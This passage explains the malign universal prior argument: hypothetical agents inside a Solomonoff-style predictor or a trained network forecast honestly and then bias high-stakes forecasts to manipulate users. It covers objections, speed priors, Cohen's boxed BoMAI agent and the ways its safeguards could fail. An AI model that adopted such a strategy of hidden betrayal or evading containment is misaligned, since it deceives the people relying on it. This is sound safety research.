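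Faster or more efficient hardware might help with the second game by producing less heat, but it would not help with the first, because AIXItl still could not write to its registers. Battery-powered robots face an everyday version of the second game. A 100-watt-hour battery can run a 50-watt computer for at most two hours, even if the robot never moves, so the robot may do better by computing less.

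### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI's hypotheses are environments that take its actions as input and return observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an agent whose hypotheses are universes that include the agent itself. This agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions can be evidence about the rest of the universe.

Suppose two robots with the same software meet in a corridor. The first gives equal probability to two universes. In one, each robot keeps to its right 90 per cent of the time, and in the other, each keeps to its left 90 per cent of the time. At first, the chance that the second robot will keep right is 50 per cent. If the first robot then finds itself keeping right, the probability of the first universe rises to 90 per cent, and the chance that the second robot will also keep right rises to 82 per cent.

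The inference about the two robots is correct because they run the same software. The same reasoning becomes a causal delusion when a network copies an operator who could see which corridor was clear, because the network's own choice doesn't depend on which corridor is clear.

A universal prior gives more weight to universes that contain similar agents, because one description can serve for several of them. If a robot's controller takes 10,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies takes nearly 10,000 bits less to describe than one with two unrelated controllers of that size. Similar agents can also cooperate where classical game theory predicts they will not. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that knows it is playing against an exact copy can expect the copy to make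 the same choice, so it cooperates.

The agent's predictions can converge to the truth only if its class of hypotheses includes the true universe, which contains the agent itself. Ordinary programs cannot describe that universe exactly, for the same reason that AIXI cannot represent itself. The framework therefore uses reflective oracles, a mathematical device from 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to print a 1, even if that program can consult the same oracle.

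A diagonal argument would normally make this impossible. A program could use the oracle to check whether its own probability of printing a 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by returning "yes" with probability one half. The program then prints a 1 with probability exactly one half, where the oracle can return either answer.

This lets the agent represent its own body. It can consider a universe in which its actions become random after a blow to its chip, or one in which an engineer replaces the chip. But it still has no experience of its own destruction, so the probability it gives to that outcome depends heavily on the prior. Predicting its own actions would not be enough to win the trading game unless those actions could also change its registers. Because its class includes every computable universe, Putnam's argument still applies, and no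 computer can run the agent in full.

The framework's designers suggest their theory could help explain current AI agents built on models that predict actions and observations together. One such model, DreamZero, controls a physical robot by generating its next movements together with video of their expected results. Ye and colleagues chose this design to keep the movements consistent with the video, not to let the robot reason about itself.

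## The malign prior argument, step by step

Solomonoff's prior gives longer programs less weight but doesn't penalize long running times. A short program can therefore simulate a whole universe for billions of years without being penalized, and intelligent agents might evolve in that universe. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that such agents could take control of some of the prior's most important forecasts. Xu (2020) added examples, objections and replies in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Most of the later debate has taken place on the forum LessWrong, where *Malign Prior Arguments* lists the main posts. The participants rely mostly on rough estimates and thought experiments rather than proofs.

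The argument concerns the exact prior, so this section sets aside for now the proofs that no computer can run it. Suppose a robot inspects a power station. An exact Solomonoff predictor forecasts what the robot's camera will show, and these forecasts determine whether the robot opens a valve.

### A detour can be shorter than the direct route

Xu imagines a programming language in which programmers have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. A program of 1,000 letters takes 10,000 characters to write directly. But the language has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as ordinary code. Typing exec takes 40 characters, so a programmer who uses it needs only about 1,044 characters in total. Nearly all the shortest programs in this language therefore use exec, and if ordinary code lacks some safety feature, these programs lack it too.

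To predict what the robot's camera will see, a program might simulate the power station, the whole Earth, or our universe from its beginning. It could instead simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and send out what the camera sees. If that universe is simple enough, this program could be the shortest, but its forecasts would depend on what the inhabitants chose to send.

The argument has five premises:

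1. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent agents evolve.
2. Some of these agents work out which features of their universe a program could most easily read out as data, and learn to control them.
3. Some of them have reasons to influence people in other universes who rely on the prior.
4. They can predict a user's data well enough to gain weight, and then bias the forecasts that matter to them.
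5. Their total weight can rival that of the honest hypothesis, the program that simulates our universe and reads off the robot's camera.

If all five are true, the agents control a large share of the forecast at the moment when the robot decides about the valve.

### The comparison in bits

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Honest hypothesis | Bits | Malign hypothesis | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
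| Laws and starting state of our universe | 300 | Laws and starting state of a simpler universe | 150 |
| Where, when and how to read the camera | 250 | An output channel that its agents can control | 100 |
| | | The agents try this and use the right channel | 30 |
| | | They choose this robot as their target | 200 |
| **Total** | **550** | **Total** | **480** |

The malign hypothesis is 70 bits shorter, so as long as both match the record, it has about 10^21 times the weight of the honest one. If choosing the target took 300 bits instead of 200, the honest hypothesis would be 30 bits shorter and would have about a billion times the weight of the malign one. The conclusion depends heavily on how many bits it takes to choose the target, which nobody knows how to measure.

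The agents can pick out the robot in fewer than 550 bits because they do not have to consider everything a program could read out. The honest program needs its 550 bits to distinguish this camera from things like the temperature at every point in empty space. The agents can search simulated universes for people who use the prior to make important decisions, then choose a target at random. If they find 2^200 equally attractive targets, specifying one takes 200 bits. The search might take an enormous amount of computation, but the prior does not penalize running time. The program also does not have to describe the search, because the agents devise it themselves.

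Xu estimates two of the savings. First, the agents can ignore users whose universal machine makes the agents' own universe long to describe. If between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable machine, this saves 20 to 30 bits. Second, if one decision in a thousand is important, ignoring the rest saves another 10 bits. In the table, though, the agents need to save more than 280 bits to offset those needed to specify their universe, their channel and their decision to act. Most of that saving would have to come from ignoring everything that isn't a predictor's data.

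Xu also notes that a universe with agents might take 10 to 1,000 bytes to describe, while the record of anyone making an important decision with the prior contains a million bytes or more of information. This leaves plenty of room to describe agents with suitable goals. A commenter objected that the agents compete with the honest hypothesis, not with the raw record. Xu replied that the million bytes already measure the record's shortest description. Even so, the agents have no advantage on any part of the record that they cannot infer from the importance of the decision, because their program must encode those bits just as the honest program does.

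Agents looking for consequential decisions would rarely target a robot vacuum cleaner, so picking it out could take them more bits than the honest program needs in total.

### Whether short programs contain agents

Xu's example of a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers competing to write the shortest version have produced programs of 96, 39, 32 and 6 bytes in different languages. Xu guesses that an 8-by-8 starting pattern, which takes 8 bytes, could lead to intelligent life. He allows another 2 bytes for a rule such as "read this cell at long intervals". With some margin, the total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits.

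The guess about the starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Small patterns in the Game of Life can grow forever, and a 12-cell pattern in a related game copies itself, but growth and self-copying are far simpler than intelligence. A better reason to accept the premise is that people built the robot, so the honest hypothesis also has to describe a universe with intelligent life. If such universes take many bits to describe, both hypotheses become longer.

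The agents might even live in a universe like ours. In the example, specifying their universe would then take 300 bits instead of 150, raising their total to 630. They would need a way to choose their target with 80 fewer bits just to match the competing hypothesis.

### Whether agents can find the output channel

A universal machine computes on its work tapes and prints its forecasts on a separate output tape. One critic objects that the agents live on the work tapes and cannot see what the machine prints. Suppose the machine's rules contain 80 places where it could print a 0, print a 1 or print nothing. The agents would have to guess the right arrangement out of 3^80 possibilities, which would take about 127 bits. For every machine that prints a 1 in response to some event, an equally simple machine prints a 0 instead.

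Christiano replies that the agents do not need to know. They can send their data through many plausible channels at once, such as the most energetic events in their universe or a pattern they repeat in many places. Most of these attempts will fail, but most ways of reading data from our universe also miss the robot's camera, which its designers did not try to make easy to read. The relevant comparison is between the chance of reading a signal that agents have tried to make conspicuous and the chance of reading one particular camera.

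The agents can push a forecast in the direction they want despite the symmetry between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot's record is 0101 and they want it to expect a 1. They send 01011. A machine that reverses their signal prints 10100, which the robot's first observation, 0, rules out. Only machines that read the signal as intended keep any weight, so the agents lose one bit to the possible reversal but never push the forecast the wrong way. The honest program also loses one bit, because it must specify how the camera's signals become 0s and 1s.

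Xu considers two related objections. The simplest channels may start printing long before any agents exist, and some may print too fast for anyone to control. On the first objection, the honest program also has to specify a late starting time, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, such as 10^(10^100), which takes eleven characters to write. For fast channels, the agents can calculate the whole message in advance, or use a slower channel if physics prevents them from controlling the fast one.

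These replies show that the agents could have some influence without seeing the output tape, but not that their best channel requires fewer bits than the camera. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) also asks how agents inside a computable universe could reason about an uncomputable prior.

### Whether they would bother

Simulating other universes would use resources that the agents could put towards things they value in their own universe. Xu replies that they would need to do most of this work only once and could then use it to influence many universes. They could also decide at random whether to try. Acting with a probability of 1 per cent reduces their expected resource use a hundredfold and adds less than 7 bits to the malign hypothesis. In the example, that would reduce its lead from 70 bits to about 63.

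Different civilisations would also want different things, so their influence might cancel out. But if one civilisation's universe is 10 bits simpler than the next simplest, it has about a thousand times the weight, and the others barely matter. If a hundred civilisations have equal weight, each could try to influence any given decision with a probability of 1 per cent, so that on average only one does. They might also practise acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other will do.

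A related objection, raised in the comments under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), is that knowing you are in a simulation doesn't let you infer what the simulators want, because they could want anything. Wyeth replies that if only one universe is suited to the attack, its program determines what its inhabitants want, and that if there are several, their values might still push in a common direction. The objection would be stronger against a predictor that had to guess the simulators' values. The exact predictor doesn't have to, because it runs every program and so computes what the agents do.

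If the robot's designers could make it refuse to act on malign forecasts, and the agents knew they would therefore gain nothing, the agents would have no reason to interfere. But another commenter under Wyeth's post points out that the robot needs forecasts to choose any action, and that a malign forecast looks like any other belief about the world, so the robot cannot simply decide to ignore it.

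As a different defence, Xu suggests letting precise details of history determine the choice of universal machine. The agents would then have to simulate that history to know which machine the robot uses. Otherwise, they could not concentrate on users whose machine favours them. The defence fails against agents with enough computing power to simulate the history.

### Whether they would outweigh their rivals

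A program that predicts correctly for a billion readings and then starts to deceive would be more complicated than one that always predicts correctly if somebody had to write the switch into it. Xu replies that the program contains only a simple universe, and that agents in that universe decide to switch. The argument still has to count how likely they are to make that decision, which is part of the 30 bits in the table.

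A more serious rival is a program that finds important decisions without any agents. It would search simulated universes for people who rely on the prior, and predict their data accurately forever. The critic who raised the problem of the output tape estimated the costs of both programs:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 |
| The output has not already started | 18 |
| The agents guess a channel they can control | 40 |
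| They decide to imitate the data of important users | 15 |
| They decide to deceive those users later | 5 |
| **Total for the agents** | **96** |
| **A program that searches for important users directly** | **30** |

Both programs need the same number of bits to pick out this robot from among the important users, so the table leaves those bits out. On these estimates, the direct program has 2^66 times the weight of the agents. But the critic gave wide ranges, including 18 to 150 bits for finding a channel and 18 to 100 bits for the direct program, and later lowered the channel estimate to 25 bits.

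Christiano disagrees with the comparison. He thinks that if a short program can search universes for important users, an even shorter one can search for a signal that agents have built to attract such a search. The agents would choose whatever kind of signal is easiest to specify, whereas the direct program has to specify what counts as an important use of the prior. This is a good reason to expect the program that searches for the signal to be competitive, but it does not settle which program is shorter.

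The agents also do not need an exact simulation of the robot, because log loss favours whichever predictor assigns the right probabilities on average. If the agents can estimate which streams important users feed into the prior, and in what proportions, no other predictor can do better on average over those streams. Christiano infers that the agents' weight will tend to grow as users collect more data. This argument applies only to users whom the agents care about, and only while the agents predict honestly.

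### Why the convergence theorem does not refute it

The convergence theorem and the regret bound limit the predictor's total error, but not when the errors occur. In the example, the regret bound lets the predictor lose up to 550 bits more than the honest hypothesis.

Suppose the robot has run for a year and taken about three billion readings, and only the two programs in the first table still match its record. For simplicity, both are deterministic. The predictor has lost about 480 bits in total, all while ruling out other programs. The robot must now predict whether opening the valve will cause a leak. The honest program correctly predicts a leak, and the agents' program predicts none. Because the agents' program has a 70-bit lead, the predictor gives the correct outcome a probability of about 2^(−70).

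The robot opens the valve. The leak rules out the agents' program, and the error adds 70 bits to the predictor's loss, bringing the total to 550, which is exactly what the regret bound allows. The predictor's forecasts may be perfect from then on, and they converge to the truth as the theorem requires, but the leak has already caused damage.

The agents could avoid risking all their weight on one forecast by giving the correct outcome a probability of 1/4 instead of 0. Each such forecast would reduce their lead over the honest program by 2 bits, so they could do this 35 times before the honest program caught up. A second civilisation could also remain in the mixture after the first lost its weight.

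A reviewer of Xu's post argues that the theorem still limits the problem. No computable predictor can outperform Solomonoff induction by more than a fixed number of bits, so agents who keep distorting the forecasts eventually lose their influence. The reviewer says the problem should disappear if users collect enough data before relying on the predictor. Christiano answers that the agents can wait for decisions on which feedback comes too late. A year of ordinary readings does not separate the two programs in the example, because both predict those readings equally well. More data would help only if it included cases like the valve and the agents could not tell those cases from the real decision.

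The argument is therefore weaker when a robot can check every important forecast and recover from mistakes. A robot that expects a clear corridor and bumps into a box can easily correct its forecast, but it may not be able to recover if a wrong forecast leads it to flood the power station.

The guarantee is weaker still for an agent that chooses its own actions, because it never sees what would have happened if it had acted differently. If AIXI wrongly predicts that entering a certain room will cause disaster, it stays out and never collects the readings that would correct the error. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that AIXI does not explore enough to overcome a bad prior and can keep its initial bias forever. Designers can reduce this problem by adding a separate incentive to explore, but in a power station some experiments are too dangerous to try.

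### Whether the prior is to blame

Even people who accept most of the premises disagree about what has gone wrong. Wyeth used to think that the agents were not really attacking anyone, because if the prior correctly assigns weight to the possibility that its user is in a simulation, the user should take that possibility seriously too. He has partly changed his mind, with many reservations, because Solomonoff induction, like AIXI in the anvil problem, has no hypothesis in which a computer is running it. The agents may be able to exploit this.

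The reviewer who relied on the convergence theorem also attributes the problem to the predictor's inability to represent itself. The theorem assumes a computable source, but once the predictor's forecasts affect its surroundings, the source depends on an uncomputable process. The reviewer expects a better theory of predictors inside the world to remove the malign agents as well. Christiano doubts this, because a predictor that can represent itself using a reflective oracle seems to have the same problem.

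Another reviewer of Xu's post thinks the problem would affect any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, reasons well about other possible universes, and has hypotheses about its own observations. In the reviewer's story, seven wizards summon a being to save their world. The being wonders why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid. The laws of that world do not explain this, but a simulation would, because simulators who wanted to influence such a being would simulate its point of view. The being concludes that it is in a simulation and starts to serve the simulators.

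The being's question corresponds to the 250 bits that the honest program uses to locate the camera. The agents reduce this number by putting their data where it is easy to find. The reviewer therefore suggests that hypotheses describe the world without singling out the predictor's own observations, which would remove much of the agents' advantage. This would be a substantial change, because Solomonoff induction predicts one particular stream of observations.

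Matolcsi (2024) makes the argument without the prior in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*. His example is an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity asks it whether the President will be satisfied in ten years if humanity fights a neighbouring alien civilisation, or if it gives in to the aliens' demands. On ordinary evidence, war would turn out better. But the Oracle reasons that simulating such important moments takes few resources, so it is probably in a simulation. It also reasons that most simulators would have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and would show it a dissatisfied President after a war. It therefore predicts that giving in will satisfy the President.

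Matolcsi argues that the Solomonoff version has the same structure as his own. In his version, the simulators outweigh the real world because they run many simulations. In the Solomonoff version, they may run only one, but they put it somewhere that takes few bits to describe. Matolcsi's version avoids the questions about simple universes and output tapes, but it needs its own assumptions about how many simulations exist and who runs them.

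He thinks the main mistake is to ask the Oracle for probabilities when the decision depends on expected values. Suppose there are a million simulated power-station robots for every real one, but opening the real valve matters a billion times as much as opening a simulated one. A robot in this position has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being real. But weighted by the stakes, the real case counts a thousand times as much as all the simulations together, so the robot should act as though it were real.

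Solomonoff induction cannot make this correction, because it gives the robot a single probability that already averages over both cases. AIXI does calculate expected values, but only of its own reward. A unit of reward in a simulation counts as much as a unit in the real power station, so agents who control the simulation can still influence AIXI by promising it more reward.

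## Whether the argument applies to length-limited and time-limited predictors

The malign prior argument concerns an exact Solomonoff predictor, which no robot can run. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the agents in the argument face the same limit, because they live inside a computer program. They cannot calculate the universal prior or simulate a universe in which somebody else does. Christiano's original post and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describe agents who search simulated universes for important users of the prior. Any users they find must be running something computable instead.

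### Agents who influence one prior and understand another

Nostalgebraist thinks this substitution ruins the agents' plan. People who need forecasts cannot wait while a program simulates a universe, so a practical predictor stops slow programs or gives them less weight. The agents' program is short but extremely slow, because it simulates billions of years of stars and empty space before any agents exist. Because it is short, it has a large weight in the universal prior, but the agents cannot work out what influence they would want to have there. They can understand a practical predictor, but their program is so slow that it has almost no weight in one.

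One commenter accepted most of this but blamed the thought experiment, which never explains how anyone came to have an uncomputable prior. Because a robot's predictor is always computable, the objection leaves open whether the predictor gives the agents' program any noticeable weight, which depends on the design. It also leaves open whether agents with some weight could learn enough about the predictor to exploit it.

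### Why a simulation of oneself runs late

The agents might try to learn what a predictor will do by simulating its user. If their program has any weight in that predictor, the predictor runs it, so the simulated user's computer contains a copy of the agents' world. The copy runs slower than the original because the agents must also simulate the user's surroundings and every other program in the predictor.

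Suppose the predictor spends one step in a million on the agents' program, and the agents need a thousand steps of their own world to simulate one step of the predictor. Their simulated predictor then runs a billion times slower than the real one. By the time the simulated predictor reads their signal, the real one will have read it long ago, and the agents can no longer change what they sent.

Nostalgebraist concedes that the agents might infer what will happen instead of simulating it. Guessing the output channel this way could be easy, because the predictor will probably reuse a channel it has used before. Choosing the signal is harder, since the agents have to forecast events in the user's world long before their simulation reaches those events.

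A defender of the argument thought theorists could assume the agents' approximations were good. Nostalgebraist answered that some small errors change the whole result, as when an engineer ignores the thin layer of slow air next to an aircraft wing and gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. If each nested model is 1 per cent less accurate than the one containing it, a hundred levels might be enough to lose the signal. The defender replied that rough models of the deeper levels are often good enough. Some chess programs play well even though they estimate the value of a position as if both players will move at random from then on. Agents could likewise use a crude model of themselves inside the user's predictor.

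Nobody in the discussion had a formal model that could settle this. The chess example shows that errors do not have to build up. But chess programmers could check their shortcuts by playing games, while the agents never see the real user and could test their methods only on predictors small enough to simulate in full.

The defender also suggested giving everyone a reflective oracle, which lets a program reason about a predictor that contains it. A critic replied that the oracle's answers might be useless, because if the agents always do the opposite of what it predicts, its only consistent answer is a coin toss. The defender countered that other situations leave few consistent answers. If only two of 2^100 possible messages are consistent, the oracle has supplied 99 of the 100 bits. This exchange matters for the theory of ideal predictors, but a robot has no reflective oracle.

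### Steering a predictor by inference

The same defender compared the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. Without simulating the government, the expert can guess which signs of competence officials look for and where the other nine are weak, and use these guesses to gain influence. Another commenter objected that the other nine can do the same, so the expert has to predict them as well. The defender replied that the expert who does this best will win.

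The comparison answers nostalgebraist's claim that it is hard to imagine one member of a search steering the whole search, but it does not show that the agents could steer one. The expert lives in the same country as the officials and can watch how they behave, while the agents have to infer everything about a user they never observe.

Another reply is that a malign hypothesis only has to predict more efficiently than the predictor that contains it. A predictor that made the best possible use of every step would rule out such a hypothesis, but real predictors fall short of this, and truncation is very inefficient. With a length limit of 30 bits, truncation gives each program about a billionth of the total computing time. A clever program could easily use its share more efficiently than the mixture uses the total, but it would still have to do its work within that share.

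A third commenter argued that approximations can be malign if they are good enough. Any approximation that people could run gives the agents' program a weight of exactly zero, because nobody has the computing power to run the program long enough to produce output. A hypothetical user in a universe with vastly more computing power could run the program, and the agents could then bias that user's forecasts. The reply is sound, and it restores the argument for such a user. It also implies that a robot in our universe is safe from such programs as long as its computer is too small to run them.

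### A hard limit on length and time

A truncated mixture gives no weight to programs that are longer than L bits or that take more than T steps. In the invented power station example, the malign program was 480 bits long, and the honest program, which simulates our universe, was 550. Both exceed the 398 bits that Lloyd's estimate allows for the whole observable universe. If a computer in that universe had to run the programs one at a time, it could not run a truncated mixture that included either of them.

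Much shorter programs might contain agents. Xu guessed that a program for a Game of Life universe with intelligent life would be about 128 bits long. Suppose a civilisation takes 10^40 steps to appear there, again an invented figure. A truncated mixture that includes this universe needs 2^128 · 10^40 steps, or about 3 × 10^78, for one forecast. A machine performing 10^15 steps a second would take about 10^56 years. A robot with the same machine and ten milliseconds per forecast has to limit programs to 23 bits and a million steps each.

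A program could save most of that time by containing an agent with no universe around it. But 23 bits is less than three characters of text, so this would work only if the designer had already built the agent into the universal machine's instructions.

A commenter under nostalgebraist's post notes that a truncated mixture covers more of the universal prior's weight as its limits rise. Supporters of the gold standard view want designers to keep raising those limits. If hardware ever allowed high enough limits, the malign program in the example would enter the mixture before the honest one because it is shorter. With L between 480 and 549 bits and a time limit long enough to run both programs, the mixture would contain the agents but not the accurate simulation of our universe that could correct them. The regret bound would still hold, but only relative to the other programs within the limits,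 which might predict much less well.

### A penalty for running time

A speed prior reduces a program's weight as its running time grows, instead of excluding the program past a time limit. The version called S_Kt divides each program's weight by its running time t, so a program that takes ten times as long loses 3.3 bits, and one that takes 10^40 extra steps loses about 133 bits.

This penalty applies to the honest program as well as the agents, because both have to simulate a universe. The table adds a rule of thumb, such as a Kalman filter with fixed settings, which simulates nothing. The rule of thumb's length and all the running times are invented, and each program has to reproduce a million readings.

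| | Honest simulation | Malign simulation | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in bits | 550 | 480 | 200 |
| Steps | 10^40 | 10^40 | 10^9 |
| Penalty for steps, in bits | 133 | 133 | 30 |
| **Total** | **683** | **613** | **230** |

The agents keep their 70-bit lead over the honest program. To lose it, they would have to be about 10^21 times slower, since a program that takes twice as long loses only one bit. They might even be faster, because they could look for shortcuts that predict what the robot's camera records without simulating every atom. If the honest program had to carry out all 10^120 operations in Lloyd's estimate, its penalty would be 399 bits. S_Fast, Schmidhuber's version, counts length twice, which would increase the agents' lead from 70 bits to 140.

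The rule of thumb starts 383 bits ahead of the agents. If it loses 0.001 bits more per reading than either simulation, at a hundred readings a second, its lead lasts a little over an hour. Without the speed penalty, the lead would last 47 minutes, so the penalty delays the agents by about 17 minutes. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time, while the benefit of better forecasts grows with every reading.

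An exact speed prior could therefore be malign too, but a robot cannot calculate one. If it runs programs in order of length plus the logarithm of running time, it can reach a score of 37 in ten milliseconds. Reaching the agents' score of 613 would take more than 10^187 steps. The robot's limited computing power protects it, not the penalty, and the same limit rules out the 200-bit rule of thumb. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes a speed prior with a fixed program length, which a computer can finish calculating, but states that it is not guaranteed to converge to the full speed prior.

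### Cohen's boxed agent

A steeper penalty might exclude the agents even if computing power were unlimited. Cohen's 2019 forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (first titled *Asymptotically Benign AGI*) tried to combine such a penalty with a proof of safe behaviour. It describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent related to AIXI. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room and prints text for a human operator, who types replies and gives rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI maximises only the current episode's reward, so it should gain nothing by changing the world outside.

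BoMAI plans with the single most probable model of its world, so it matters that this model is not malign. The first version reduced a model's weight according to the computation it used in each episode, and a constant β set how steep the penalty was. Cohen offered prizes for criticism and paid the largest, $120, to Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these discussions, for an argument about simulated aliens.

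Dai's argument starts from quantum physics, which an ordinary computer may need exponential time to simulate. If the penalty on running time is mild enough for an accurate simulation of the room to rank first within a reasonable time, it hardly affects faster programs. A short program containing a superintelligent alien could then rank first instead. The alien would invent quick ways to predict the operator and later use its position to manipulate them.

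Cohen replied that whatever method the alien uses, a program that runs the method directly must be faster than one that simulates an alien who chooses the method, runs it and eventually betrays the operator. Dai answered that the direct program might also be much longer. Christiano made the same point by comparing lengths. Suppose the laws of physics take 300 bits and a good fast approximation of them takes 5,000. A program that states the approximation needs 5,000 bits, but agents can work it out from the laws. If the program that simulates them has 480 bits, as in the earlier example, it is 4,520 bits shorter, which helps offset its extra running time.

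Cohen then suggested that the most useful methods of discovery have short descriptions, so a program that does science and predicts honestly should be shorter than one that does the same science and adds a betrayal. Christiano doubted this, because the shortest program that does good science might contain an agent with goals of its own, in which case the betrayal would need no extra code. Neither side proved its case. Cohen's first reply works when both programs have to spell out the same method, but it fails if an agent can discover a method that would take thousands of bits to write down.

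They also disagreed about how to choose β. If the penalty is too steep, the most probable model prints random bits and BoMAI is useless. If it is too mild, the aliens' model may become the most probable. Cohen proposed starting with a very steep penalty and relaxing it gradually. Dai pointed out that the designers would still have to know where the safe range ends, and they could not safely find out by trial and error.

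Christiano also objected that the proof guarantees safety only in the limit. A model loses weight when it makes a wrong prediction, so it can mislead the agent only a finite number of times. This makes safety in the limit fairly easy to prove, but a single bad episode could be a disaster. Cohen accepted that his theorem allows any finite number of bad episodes, but replied that his proof also covers models that are wrong only about actions the agent never takes. Such models would not lose weight, because their errors would never be tested.

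The published design, in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), uses a different prior, which penalises memory instead of time. A model can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and its weight is proportional to β^ℓ. With β = 1/1024, each additional cell adds a 10-bit penalty, so eight additional cells would more than cancel a 70-bit lead. The rationale is that a model needs more memory to track both the room and the outside world than to track the room alone.

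Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. They assume that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches zero. To support the assumption, they examined agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, and found that these agents used more memory in larger environments. They present this only as a proof of concept. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) confirm in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that their result requires a limit on memory rather than time.

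This assumption is plausible for the problem it was meant to solve, an agent that expects to gain by tampering with its reward from outside. It is less convincing for Dai's aliens. A program could simulate a civilisation between episodes, when its memory use isn't counted, and let it leave a compact set of forecasting rules in the ℓ cells. Those rules might need very little extra memory to mislead the agent about actions it has not tried. The leaderboard evidence does not test this case. BoMAI is also no more practical than AIXI, because it has to simulate the entire world alongside many rival models.

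### Context trees

The context trees of MC-AIXI-CTW avoid these difficulties because they cannot run programs. A context tree has no loops or working memory, so it cannot simulate an agent, no matter how deep the tree is or how fast the computer is.

Context tree weighting bases each group's forecast on the readings it has counted there, so a tree cannot copy a malign program's output, even briefly, by storing a wrong forecast in advance under one particular context. Isolating a single 96-bit context takes a tree with a code length of 191 bits. If that context has never occurred, its group gives the next bit a one-half probability of being 1. After a single 1, it gives another 1 a probability of three quarters. The mixture can become confident in a wrong forecast only if the robot's own record contains misleading readings.

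The robot in the power station could still make the wrong decision about the valve. If it has never seen a leak, its context trees have no data from which to predict one, and someone who controlled its sensors could teach it false patterns. These are ordinary failures of learning, and engineers can reduce them with better data and more secure sensors.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues replaced the most recent bits with logical questions about the whole history. The class still contains no agents as long as the computer can answer each question with a simple check. If a designer allowed questions such as "what does this program print after a billion steps?", the programs in those questions could contain agents.

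### What a predictor needs before the argument applies

The malign prior argument applies to a bounded predictor under three conditions. The predictor's hypothesis class must include programs that contain agents, the predictor must have enough computing power to run those programs until the agents make good forecasts, and its user must be worth influencing. Context trees fail the first condition, and any truncated mixture or speed prior that a robot could calculate fails the second.

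That second result depends on running programs one at a time. Impagliazzo and Levin's predictor would avoid this if one-way functions do not exist, because it estimates the total weight of all matching programs without trying each one. It limits a program's running time but allows programs that are many bits long. An agent written directly into a million-bit program might then fit, since it needs no simulated universe. The program's length would lower its initial weight, but an advantage of 0.001 bits per reading over its rivals would offset this in about four months. A program that used the same methods without the agent's goals would be a strong competitor.

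The third condition excludes most robots, including vacuum cleaners. Nostalgebraist doubts that it holds even for important users. If everyone lives inside some program and wants to know which one, the would-be manipulators could be manipulated too. Agents who reason alike might see that they would all do better if nobody manipulated the prior, and so leave it alone.

Another participant replied that some victims may not reason this way. They might look for the most probable explanation of their observations and act on its forecasts, without asking whether someone inside that explanation wanted to mislead them. A robot that acts directly on the forecasts of a mixture predictor would be a victim of this kind, because the mixture weights its hypotheses only by their prior probability and past predictive accuracy.

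## Whether the argument applies to trained neural networks

The limits that keep agents out of a truncated mixture do not necessarily keep them out of a trained neural network, because a network does not run a list of programs. Training adjusts one set of parameters until the forecasts are good, and nobody chooses how the network produces them. It could do so partly by searching for ways to achieve some goal.

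People apply the malign prior argument to neural networks in two ways. Some make the strict claim that a network comes to host agents who reason about who is using it and bias a few forecasts to influence that user. Others make a looser claim that depends on much less of the original argument. They say that training produces a learned optimiser, which predicts well until misleading its users serves its goal better.

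| Step in the original argument | Strict claim | Looser claim |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs simulate universes in which agents evolve | The network simulates such agents or works out what they would do | Not needed, because training produces the optimiser directly |
| The agents find an output channel they can control | Still needed | Not needed, because the optimiser's result is the network's output |
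| They want to influence people who use the prior | Still needed | The optimiser needs a goal other than accurate prediction |
| They predict honestly, then bias the forecasts that matter | Still needed | Still needed |
| Their weight rivals that of the honest hypothesis | Training has to arrive at this network instead of an honest one | The same |

### Agents inside a network

No current neural network could simulate a civilisation from its beginnings. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each prediction, or 1.4 × 10^11 operations. The invented civilisation in the Game of Life example took 10^40 steps to appear, as much computation as 7 × 10^28 Chinchilla predictions.

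A network might instead reason about such civilisations without simulating them. The reviewer who told the story of the seven wizards thinks a sufficiently powerful neural network could do this. The being in the story estimates what kinds of civilisation are common and what they would want from a being in its position, though it cannot predict any single universe in detail.

A commenter replied that he could not imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in an argument of this kind, because he would also doubt whether it was the right thing to think about. He added that concrete motives usually outweigh abstract ones in people. The reviewer answered that evidence could change this, and that a careful reasoner would have to take the simulation hypothesis seriously if it predicted the exact values of physical constants that nothing else explained.

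The strict claim requires a network that forecasts camera images to develop a theory of other universes, and that theory to override what the images suggest. Nobody has found evidence of this, and such a theory has no obvious use in forecasting images. It could happen in a system far more capable than today's robots, but the argument gives no reason to expect it from training on sensor data.

### Learned optimisers

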